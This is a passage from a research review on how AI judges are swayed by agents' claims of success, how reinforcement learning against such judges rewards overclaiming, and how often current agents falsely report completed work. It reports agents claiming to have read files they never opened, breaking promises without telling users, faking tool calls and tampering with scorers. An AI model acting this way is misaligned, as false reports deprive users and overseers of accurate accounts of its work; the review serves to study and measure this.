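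The two cases need different fixes. If the agent invented the refund, a judge that passes the run has given the agent's message more weight than the record, and it would do better to give the message less. If the agent issued the wrong kind of refund, the judge has missed a mismatch between the request and the action. Giving the message less weight would not help, because the judge would need information about the correct action. In Advani's test, supplying that information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.63, so the lack of it is probably not the whole problem.

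### Changing only the final message

The rewriting experiment described earlier avoids most of these difficulties because it compares each run with a rewritten version of itself. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). This is the best evidence in Advani's paper that a closing message alone can sway a judge.

The 24% is a rough estimate. With 45 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 39%. Both judges kept their verdict in about three-quarters of the cases, so the claim usually did not outweigh the rest of the record.

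The flips could also have two causes, because the new message replaced the agent's admission that the task had failed with a false claim of success. A judge that had relied on the admission instead of finding the failure itself might change its verdict even if the agent closed with "Thank you for contacting us." The experiment lacks a version with a neutral closing like this, which would show how much of the 24% comes from believing the claim and how much from losing the admission.

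The figure is also hard to generalize to ordinary false successes. The experiment used runs in which the agent had originally given up, so the record probably contained clear signs of failure. When an agent has made a plausible but wrong change, the record contains less evidence against a success claim, so the claim might matter more. But the record may also look successful enough for the judge to pass the run without any claim. It would help to replace the ending of each false success with an honest admission of failure and count how many runs no longer pass, but Advani did not run this experiment.

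### Judges misled by a web agent's reasoning

Claims made earlier in a run can mislead judges too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only a web agent's narration, so that it described progress the agent hadn't made, raised the false-pass rates of two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, by 20 to 30 percentage points.

Similar mistakes occur without anyone altering the text. Lù and colleagues examined errors by a GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench, their benchmark of web-agent runs. Besides the search filter that was never applied, they describe a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the one requested. The judge accepted the statement and passed the run. Lù and colleagues note that a judge without the screenshot can make this mistake because it has little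 to check the agent's description against, in which case its limited view is at least partly to blame.

Two of their other examples don't fit the idea that judges simply believe what agents say. In one, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the shopping cart, reported that it had found the cereal, and stopped. The judge passed the run on the grounds that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, but the agent had not claimed to have bought anything.

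In the other example, a user wanted to know the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent brought the answer up on the screen, then reported that the task was impossible. The judge passed this run too. If it had given the ending too much weight, it would probably have failed the run. This looks more like the opposite mistake, in which a judge sees progress during the run and pays too little attention to how it ends.

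Lù and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of error and give no counts, so the examples don't show which type is most common. Their overall results show that the GPT-4o judge was generous. It passed 83% of the successful runs, but 30% of the runs it passed were failures. On WebArena, one of the five sets of web tasks, experts gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 33%, while the judge gave it 53%.

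### Newer judges are stricter

Judges released since then behave quite differently on the same benchmark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested four of them on 292 of the benchmark's runs, 92 of which the experts had judged successful. The judges' precision was between 77% and 89%, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

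| Judge | Failed runs passed (of 200) | Successful runs passed (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 (2%) | 32 (35%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 6 (3%) | 50 (54%) |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 14 (7%) | 60 (65%) |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 17 (8.5%) | 58 (63%) |

These judges rejected nearly all of the failed runs and a large share of the good ones, so they did not accept whatever agents reported.

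The strictness comes partly from the pass threshold. Subramanian asked each judge for a probability of success and counted anything above 0.5 as a pass. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was between 0.87 and 0.93. Claude Haiku 5.5 therefore ranked most successes above most failures, even though it passed only about a third of the successes. With a lower threshold, it would have passed more successes and more failures.

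The limits on what the judges saw may also have affected their verdicts. They received no screenshots, the final page was shortened, and the agent's reasoning at each step was cut to its first 400 characters. These limits could have made a judge stricter by hiding evidence of success, but they could also have removed some misleading claims. The comparison with the older GPT-4o judge is only approximate, because the 292 runs are a subset of the original benchmark and the instructions were different.

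These AUROC values can't be compared directly with the 0.48 to 0.58 on τ²-bench because the two tests include different kinds of failure. Advani compared successes only with failures that ended in a confident message. The web runs include every kind of failure, and some are easier to spot, such as agents repeating the same steps or getting stuck. A judge could score 0.9 on this mixture and still struggle to tell the confident failures from successes. The tasks and most of the models also differ, so it is unclear how much better the newer judges would do on Advani's runs.

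A judge with a low false-pass rate may still be swayed by claims of success. If a strict judge passed 1% of failed runs without a claim and 5% with one, it would rarely be wrong, but most of its wrong passes would depend on the claim. Subramanian tested a similar effect on pairs of written answers. He appended a statement to the wrong answer that vouched for its correctness, and counted how often a judge that had picked the right answer changed its verdict. This happened in 5.0% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, 1.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.6, both with and without reasoning.

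Those rates are far below Advani's 24%, but the judges had several advantages. Subramanian had told them to ignore claims about grading. They could also compare the wrong answer with a better one, which a judge of a single trajectory cannot do. This comparison may be important, because Kev-4B, a small model, changed its verdict in 9.8% of cases when it compared two answers directly and in 25.3% when it scored each answer separately. Subramanian did not report results from separate scoring for the four larger judges in this test. Finally, a judge can often check a written answer by reading it, but cannot check a claim about a refund that way because the claim is about an event outside the text.

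His tests of tone suggest another explanation for the pattern on τ²-bench. The four judges changed 58% to 91% of their verdicts when the better of two answers was rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad, with its substance unchanged. A cheerful rewrite of the worse answer changed only 2% to 9%. Some of the penalty is reasonable, since most people would prefer a polite answer to an angry one. But if judges of agent runs behave similarly, they may penalize apologetic endings more than they reward confident ones. Either tendency would make honest failures look worse than false successes, but only rewarding confident claims would lead a judge to pass failed runs it would otherwise reject.

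### Outside claims that override a judge's own checks

No published study appears to have tested how judges released in 2026 respond when an agent's own closing claim is changed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tests the effect of an outside reviewer's opinion instead. It used four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, on five sets of tasks. The judges had the full trajectory and could run code, query databases and open the files the agent had worked on. Each judge assessed a run three times without a note and three times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed it. The note always contradicted the judge's original majority verdict.

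The false notes overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts. A judge with access to the end state may still not act on what it finds there. In 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then gave the note's verdict instead. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still failed the run because the expert had supposedly failed it.

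Brown and colleagues also varied the note itself, this time with Sonnet 4.6 marking which types of error a failed run contained. Stating that an error was present influenced the judge much more than asking it to check for the error, and "definitely" influenced it more than "might". A note that named a reviewer but gave no opinion had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, so the judge was responding to the confident assertion and not just to the extra text.

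An agent's closing message is also a confident assertion, but a judge has much less reason to defer to the agent it is assessing than to an expert. Consistent with this, the note had only about half as much effect when it appeared as one of the agent's turns in the middle of the run as when it appeared in the judge's instructions or in a user message at the end. Because the speaker and the position changed together, the smaller effect could be due to distrust of the agent, the note's position, or both.

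False notes of failure also did more damage than false notes of success on four of the five sets of tasks. This fits the tone results and suggests that judges are easier to talk out of a correct pass than into a wrong one. False notes of success did more damage only on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges may have seen parts of this popular benchmark in training. They also point out that its trajectories include passing tests the agent ran before it stopped, which give the judge some evidence for a note that claims success. Agents' own closing claims often have similar support in the record, because an agent usually reports success after something it tried appeared to work.

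## How a judge that trusts success claims rewards overclaiming

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the judge supplying that reward passes some failed runs because the agent said they had succeeded, training can teach the agent to claim success more often. This incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but the evidence that it has shaped real agents is less direct, and another explanation fits much of it.

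### What a false claim earns

Suppose an agent has failed a task and has only its final message left to write. Let f₁ be the chance that the judge passes the run if the agent claims success, and f₀ the chance if it admits the failure. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, claiming success gains the agent an average of

f₁ − f₀

For example, if a judge passes the kettle run 30% of the time with the false refund message and 5% of the time with an honest one, the false message raises the run's chance of passing by 25 percentage points.

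The incentive to overclaim depends on how much more often the judge passes failed runs when the agent claims success, not on how often the judge is wrong overall. A judge that passed 40% of failed runs whatever the agent wrote would be a bad judge, but it would not reward false claims. Even a strict judge that was rarely wrong would reward them if they made a failed run more likely to pass.

A program that checks only the end state, such as the database check in τ-bench, ignores the agent's closing message, so f₁ equals f₀ and the gain is zero. This removes the incentive to overclaim but doesn't create one to be honest. An agent that already makes false claims would get the same reward for them as for admitting failure, so training with this check would not correct the habit.

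Advani's rewording test suggests a gap of about 0.25 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap is probably smaller for the stricter judges that Subramanian tested on web tasks. If half of the failed runs in that test ended in a claim of success, f₁ was at most 4% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 17% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. A smaller gap slows the learning but doesn't reverse it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, raising the rate of false claims by a given amount would take about six times as many updates with a gap of 0.04 as with a gap of 0.25.

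### Eight failed attempts at one task

Many training methods have the agent attempt the same task several times and compare the results. One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (r − m) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

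Suppose the agent tries the kettle refund eight times and always fails. It claims success in four attempts and admits failure in the other four. The judge passes one of the claims and none of the admissions, so the gap in pass rates is one quarter. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim that the judge passed | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
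| 3 claims that the judge rejected | 0 | −0.38 | −1.13 |
| 4 admissions | 0 | −0.38 | −1.51 |

The four claims have an average advantage of +0.38 and the four admissions an average of −0.38. Three of the claims received no reward, but the advantage of the one that passed is large enough to make the claims' average positive. Training on this group therefore makes false claims more likely and admissions less likely, even though the agent did not refund the customer in any attempt.

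With a correct outcome test, all eight attempts would get a reward of 0. No attempt would score above or below the average, so the agent would learn nothing from the group.

The number of claims the judge passes will vary from group to group. If each claim has an independent 25% chance of passing, all four fail in about 32% of such groups, and the model also learns nothing from those groups. In the other 68%, at least one claim passes, so the claims score higher on average than the admissions, which the judge never passes. The noise therefore slows learning but never favours honesty in this example.

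Some developers instead use verdicts as a filter and train the agent to imitate only the runs that passed. From this group, they would keep only the run that falsely claimed success.

### One reward for the whole run

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that training often assigns one reward at the end of a run and does not score the steps in between. Because the judge gives its verdict on the whole run, the reward does not identify which part earned it, and a high reward can reinforce behaviour that nobody checked.

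In the simplest version of GRPO, every token the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. In the attempt that passed, the order lookup, the failed refund call and the false closing sentence all get +2.65. Training still reinforces the false claim more than the failed call, because GRPO compares attempts. If all eight attempts begin with the same lookup and the same failed call, those steps get +2.65 once and −0.38 seven times, which adds up to zero. The closing messages differ, so those that claim success get a total of +1.51 and those that admit failure get −1.51.

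The same process can select among false claims. Suppose the claim that passed gave a refund reference number and the three that failed did not. Training would then make invented reference numbers more likely and plainer false claims less likely. One pass could be luck, but over many groups the agent would learn the wording the judge accepts most often.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish between what evidence a grader can inspect and how finely it assigns rewards. A grader may read the full trajectory and still return one score. It could also score each step and still reward the final message for sounding successful. Scoring each step would help only if the grader checked that message against what the agent did.

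### Why the pressure is greatest on hard tasks

An agent can make a false claim of success only when it fails, so the incentive matters most on tasks it seldom completes. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, t the share of successes that the judge passes, and q the share of failures in which the agent claims success. The average reward per attempt is

s·t + (1 − s)·[f₀ + q(f₁ − f₀)]

An agent that switched from admitting every failure to always claiming success would raise its average reward by (1 − s)(f₁ − f₀). The table shows this gain for a judge that passes every success, a quarter of false claims and no admitted failures. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the numbers but not the trend. The last column shows the numbers after this division, for large groups in which the agent claims success in half of its failures.

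| Attempts that succeed | Gain from always claiming | Gain divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 0.09 |

Hard tasks also give an agent fewer chances to learn the right behaviour. If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and any rewards in those groups come from the judge's mistakes. If it completes the task half the time, only 0.4% of groups have no success, and the agent can usually learn from attempts that worked.

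These figures assume that the judge is equally easy to mislead on easy and hard tasks. It may be easier to mislead on hard ones, because the work is often harder to check, and that would increase the pressure to overclaim. Smyth and colleagues add that as a task gets harder or more tedious, completing it takes the agent more effort, while claiming to have completed it still takes little. A training method that penalises long runs would strengthen this effect.

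### Two results from 2024

Two papers from 2024 studied the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as the reward. Both papers predate most current agents and judges, so they are useful as history and for their account of how the incentive works.

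Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an evaluator sees only part of a run. The evaluator fills in the rest with a belief about what probably happened. If the developer ignores this and trains as usual, the reward for a run s becomes

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where O(s) is what the evaluator sees, B is the probability the evaluator gives to each possible run s′, and G is the true value of a run. The sum covers all possible runs. Training therefore favours runs that look good to the evaluator, whatever their true value.

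In deceptive inflation, an agent trained on an evaluator's scores gets a higher score than the truly best policy would, and the evaluator overestimates its runs by more on average. In overjustification, the agent keeps the evaluator from underestimating it but does worse at the task as a result. If what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, an agent that is optimal for the evaluator's score but not for the true reward provably shows at least one of the two.

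In their example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs it. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add a short instruction that hides error messages, so a failed CUDA installation doesn't show up there. An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, the agent gets more reward by hiding errors than by making an honest attempt. In a small simulation, the agent learned to hide errors when the evaluator considered the two possibilities equally likely.

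The theorem is most relevant to judges with a limited view, such as one that sees only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Such a judge could reward bad behaviour even if it used its information perfectly. But the analysis assumes that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that tell the evaluator how their actions turned out, such as an AI that manages someone's money and falsely reports gains. The proof therefore does not cover false closing messages. It also describes only the best policy for a given reward and does not predict how far a real training run would move towards that policy.

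In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied real training runs of models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The rewards came from models trained to predict human ratings, which were automatic judges of a kind. In the other task, a model wrote a program and received a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. People then judged the outputs, with up to 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program, and could earn a bonus for judging correctly.

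People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The false-pass rates below cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain why the rates rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False-pass rate before | False-pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
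| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had invented evidence for wrong answers even before training. After training, people found the inventions more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree. This suggests that f₁ changes during training. As a model learns which claims pass, its false claims can become more persuasive, and the incentive to make them can grow.

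Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

The results don't transfer directly to judges of agent runs. The people in the study saw a single answer or program and had no record of tool results to check it against. The programming result also didn't depend on any claim of success. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that people wrote for them. A false closing report is only one of several kinds of misleading output that training against a weak grader can produce.

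### Evidence from o3 and newer models

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that o3, an earlier reasoning model, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation carries some weight, but an outsider would need the training records, or a comparison run with a better grader, to confirm it.

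*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested how much o3's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. The researchers used snapshots from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. To change the model's belief, they trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of made-up documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

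Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The percentages show how often each copy broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

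The late snapshot was much more sensitive to what it had learned the grader rewards. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The 87% was close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. Most of the difference came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty.

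Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests and four snapshots, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users, leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift toward the grader's preference was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

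Comparing a model with a version of it trained to cheat on its tests isolates the effect of training more cleanly. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

None of these tests measured false final reports. They are relevant because a model may respond to the gap it believes exists between f₁ and f₀, even on a task where it has never been rewarded for a false claim. One example, hand-picked by Højmark and colleagues, comes close to the question of closing messages. In its reasoning, the late snapshot wrote that its work is usually graded on "whether we call done with correct message and tests pass." It then made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user.

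The same sensitivity could make an agent more honest if it expects the grader to check its report against the record, but that honesty might disappear when it doesn't expect a check.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker but concerns final reports directly. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. Its reports often listed completed work at length, sometimes with check marks, and left out or played down what was missing. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not.

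He also had other AI agents review the work. They helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded them, and their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. One reason he gives is that when an agent cheated and exaggerated, its run accomplished less but looked better. If a developer based rewards on such reviews, some of the worst runs could receive the highest rewards.

At one point he set up a check that let the agent stop only after it wrote a sentence saying that it had thoroughly completed the task. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. The check didn't verify the claim, so in effect f₁ was 1 and f₀ was 0. This happened during use, not training, so it shows how an agent behaved when it could stop just by claiming success, but not how it learned to behave that way.

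Greenblatt suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. He calls the resulting behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes mostly from a mixture of learned habits, without any deliberate plan to deceive. He also suggests causes that don't involve a judge being fooled, such as rewards for finishing sooner, or training setups in which an agent fails if it runs out of room in its context window. These could explain why an agent stops early, but not by themselves why it then says it has finished.

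He based his account on his own experience with unusually long and difficult tasks, and newer Claude models have since replaced the two he used most. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. He was more confident that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that even experts find hard to check.

### Agents that never had to report failure

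Everything so far assumes that agents learned to overclaim because graders rewarded them for it, which Smyth and colleagues call specification gaming. They also describe a second possibility, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from rewards that were correct throughout training.

Suppose the support agent was trained only on refunds it could complete. Every run ended with a real refund and a message reporting it, so the grader was right to pass them all. The agent could have learned to issue refunds and report what happened, or to make the usual calls and report success whatever the result. Both behaviors would earn full reward because no refund failed during training. They would differ only afterward, when the payment service went down and the agent reported a refund anyway.

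In this case f₁ − f₀ would have no effect, because training contained no failed runs for the judge to pass. A better judge would have given the same rewards. Filtering can create a similar gap in the training data, because an agent trained to imitate only another agent's successful runs gets no examples of how to admit failure.

Much of the evidence fits both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that cheating is most common on its hardest tasks. Specification gaming predicts this because hard tasks offer more failures to disguise. Goal misgeneralisation also predicts it, because hard tasks differ most from tasks the agent always completed. Opus 4.5 readily admitted that it hadn't finished, which suggests that it could tell its report was incomplete but doesn't show how it learned to write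 such reports.

OpenAI's remedy for o3 is just as ambiguous. The company reports that it reduced the false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This would raise f₀ and so weaken an incentive to overclaim, but it would also give an agent that had seen only success its first examples of failure.

Other findings point to specification gaming, at least for some models. In its account of o3, OpenAI blames graders that rewarded the wrong attempts. METR investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Smyth and colleagues report that some agents expected the scorer to read their trajectories and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent that had only learned to end every task with a success report would have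 no reason to fake tool calls for the scorer to read.

Training records would be the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. A developer could count how many failed training runs ended in a false claim of success, then compare how often the grader passed those runs with how often it passed runs in which the agent admitted failure. If the grader often passed false claims and rarely passed admissions, specification gaming is plausible. If the agent almost never failed in training, it can't have learned to overclaim from the grader's mistakes.

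None of the studies above trained agents on a judge's verdicts of whole trajectories and tracked how often their failures ended in false claims. A controlled experiment that did both would give stronger evidence. It could train four copies of an agent, varying both the grader and task difficulty, and then test them all on the same new tasks that they usually fail. The two explanations predict different changes in the share of failures that end in a false claim.

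| Training tasks | Grader | If graders' mistakes are the cause | If lack of failure is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent nearly always succeeds | Judge swayed by claims | Little change | Rise |
| Agent nearly always succeeds | Outcome test | Little change | Rise |
| Agent often fails | Judge swayed by claims | Rise | Little change |
| Agent often fails | Outcome test | Little change | Little change |

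Both causes could operate at once, in which case false claims would rise in the first three rows.

Højmark and colleagues' method offers a third test that does not require repeating the original training. Researchers could teach one copy of an agent that graders check final reports against the record, and teach another copy that graders read only the report. If the first copy made far fewer false claims, the agent's reports would depend on what it expected a grader to reward. If the two copies behaved alike, the result would be harder to interpret. The agent might have learned to report success because it never failed in training, or a grader might have rewarded its false claims until they became a habit that no longer depended on what it believed about grading.

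## How often current agents overclaim in their final reports

Recent agents often report work they did not do, at least on long and tedious tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from a test called OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues had twelve models review large sets of files, then compared each final report with the files the agent had opened. In about two-thirds of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in more than half of those it claimed to have covered everything. Other studies also find high rates, but they count different things.

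### The five review tasks

In each task, the agent must write a one-page brief based on a large set of files in which the researchers planted one to four serious defects.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
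| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. Even the largest set of files fills only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Those models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. The prompts did not pressure the agents to cheat, and they asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks.

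A program worked out which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if a tool result contained at least one line that appears only in that file. An agent that searched the proofs for a common word and saw one such line from each would get credit for opening all 240. The program also counted files opened by subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work.

When an agent left at least one file unopened, Claude Opus 4.8, as judge, gave its report one of three labels. In an admission, the agent discloses that its review was incomplete. In an explicit overclaim, it claims to have read files in full when it never opened at least one of them, and adds no qualification that would excuse the gap. In an omission, it neither discloses the gap nor makes such a claim. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims "misleading".

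The judge saw the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of opened and unopened files, but not the trajectory. The program had already determined which files the agent had opened, so the judge only had to interpret the wording, and a confident report could not convince the judge that the agent had read more than it had.

In one explicit overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. In a case of omission, GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service but left out that it had never opened 85 of them, which a reader could easily assume it had. Claude Opus 5 admitted that it had not read all the proofs, saying that it had read 74 line by line and naming 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

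### What the agents claimed

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). In their final reports on those 774 runs, they explicitly claimed full coverage in 409 (52.8%), did not disclose the gap in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). The percentages in the table are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not disclose it | Claimed full coverage |
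|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
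| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Explicit overclaims varied even more, from 10% for Grok-4.6 to 74% for Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Grok and Fable both failed to tell users about the gap in about three-quarters of their incomplete reviews. In those cases, Grok usually left it out, while Fable usually made a false claim. A test that looked only for false statements would therefore make Grok appear far more honest than Fable.

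Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had seen under 10% of the text falsely claimed full coverage about as often as agents that had seen almost all of it.

The lenient rule also misses some overclaims. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the distinctive lines. In one of the proof reviews, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the distinctive lines. The program recorded the run as complete, so it does not count towards the 52.8%.

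The rule also doesn't detect false claims about checking. Some agents with a flawed proof in their context restated the faulty step correctly, then said they had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one in the file. A tool log can show that a text was in the agent's context, but not that the agent checked it.

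### Reviews with subagents

In a separate experiment with three Claude and three GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, with 600 runs in each condition. Requiring them raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. The counts below were calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
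| Claimed full coverage | 207 (61%) | 98 (50%) |
| Did not disclose the gap | 69 (20%) | 85 (44%) |
| Admitted the gap | 66 (19%) | 12 (6%) |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs because more reviews were complete. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

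The two groups of incomplete reviews are not directly comparable, so the rise does not prove that delegation makes an agent less honest. Subagents may have helped most in runs where an agent working alone would have read only a sample and said so. Those reviews would then have been completed, leaving a smaller share of admissions among the incomplete ones.

Delegation could also produce false claims in another way. The main agent may not see which files its subagents skipped, and may simply repeat their claim to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's own acknowledgement, in its system card for Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks.)

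### Missed defects

With each planted defect counted once per run, agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2%), while agents that opened every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4%). The miss rate was 42.0% for omissions and 76.8% for admissions.

Agents that overclaimed missed more defects than agents that opened every file, mainly because they had read less. The false claim itself did not cause the misses. When all the lines needed to identify a defect had appeared in the agent's context, the final report mentioned the defect 83.2% of the time. When some or all of those lines were missing, the report mentioned it 1.8% of the time.

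Agents missed the most defects in the reviews they admitted were incomplete, but a user who read the admission would know to look further. An overclaim hides that the review was incomplete, so the user has no reason to check. The comparison between admissions and the other groups also mixes easy and hard tasks, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to spot.

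### How far these rates generalise

The percentages apply only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which they acknowledge may bias the results against that model or its maker. Even so, Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve.

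There were also only five tasks, and rates differed widely between them. Repeating a task 20 times reduces the uncertainty about that task but doesn't show what would happen on other tasks. The request to explain the scope of the review also matters, because without it some agents might have said nothing about coverage, which would be an omission rather than an explicit overclaim.

A model judge from the same family as three of the agents assigned the labels. To check its consistency, Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times. It gave the same label every time for 91.1% of them, and most disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim. The overall misleading rate is therefore stable, but the judge could make the same mistake all eight times, so its consistency does not show that its labels are right.

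An agent may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If agents overclaim more when nothing indicates that their work will be checked, the rates in real use would be higher than those measured in tests.

### Other ways of counting

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files. They count a deception when

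Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the trajectory. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report looks successful but the trajectory shows a failure. They tested 11 models on 200 tasks and used GPT-5 as the judge.

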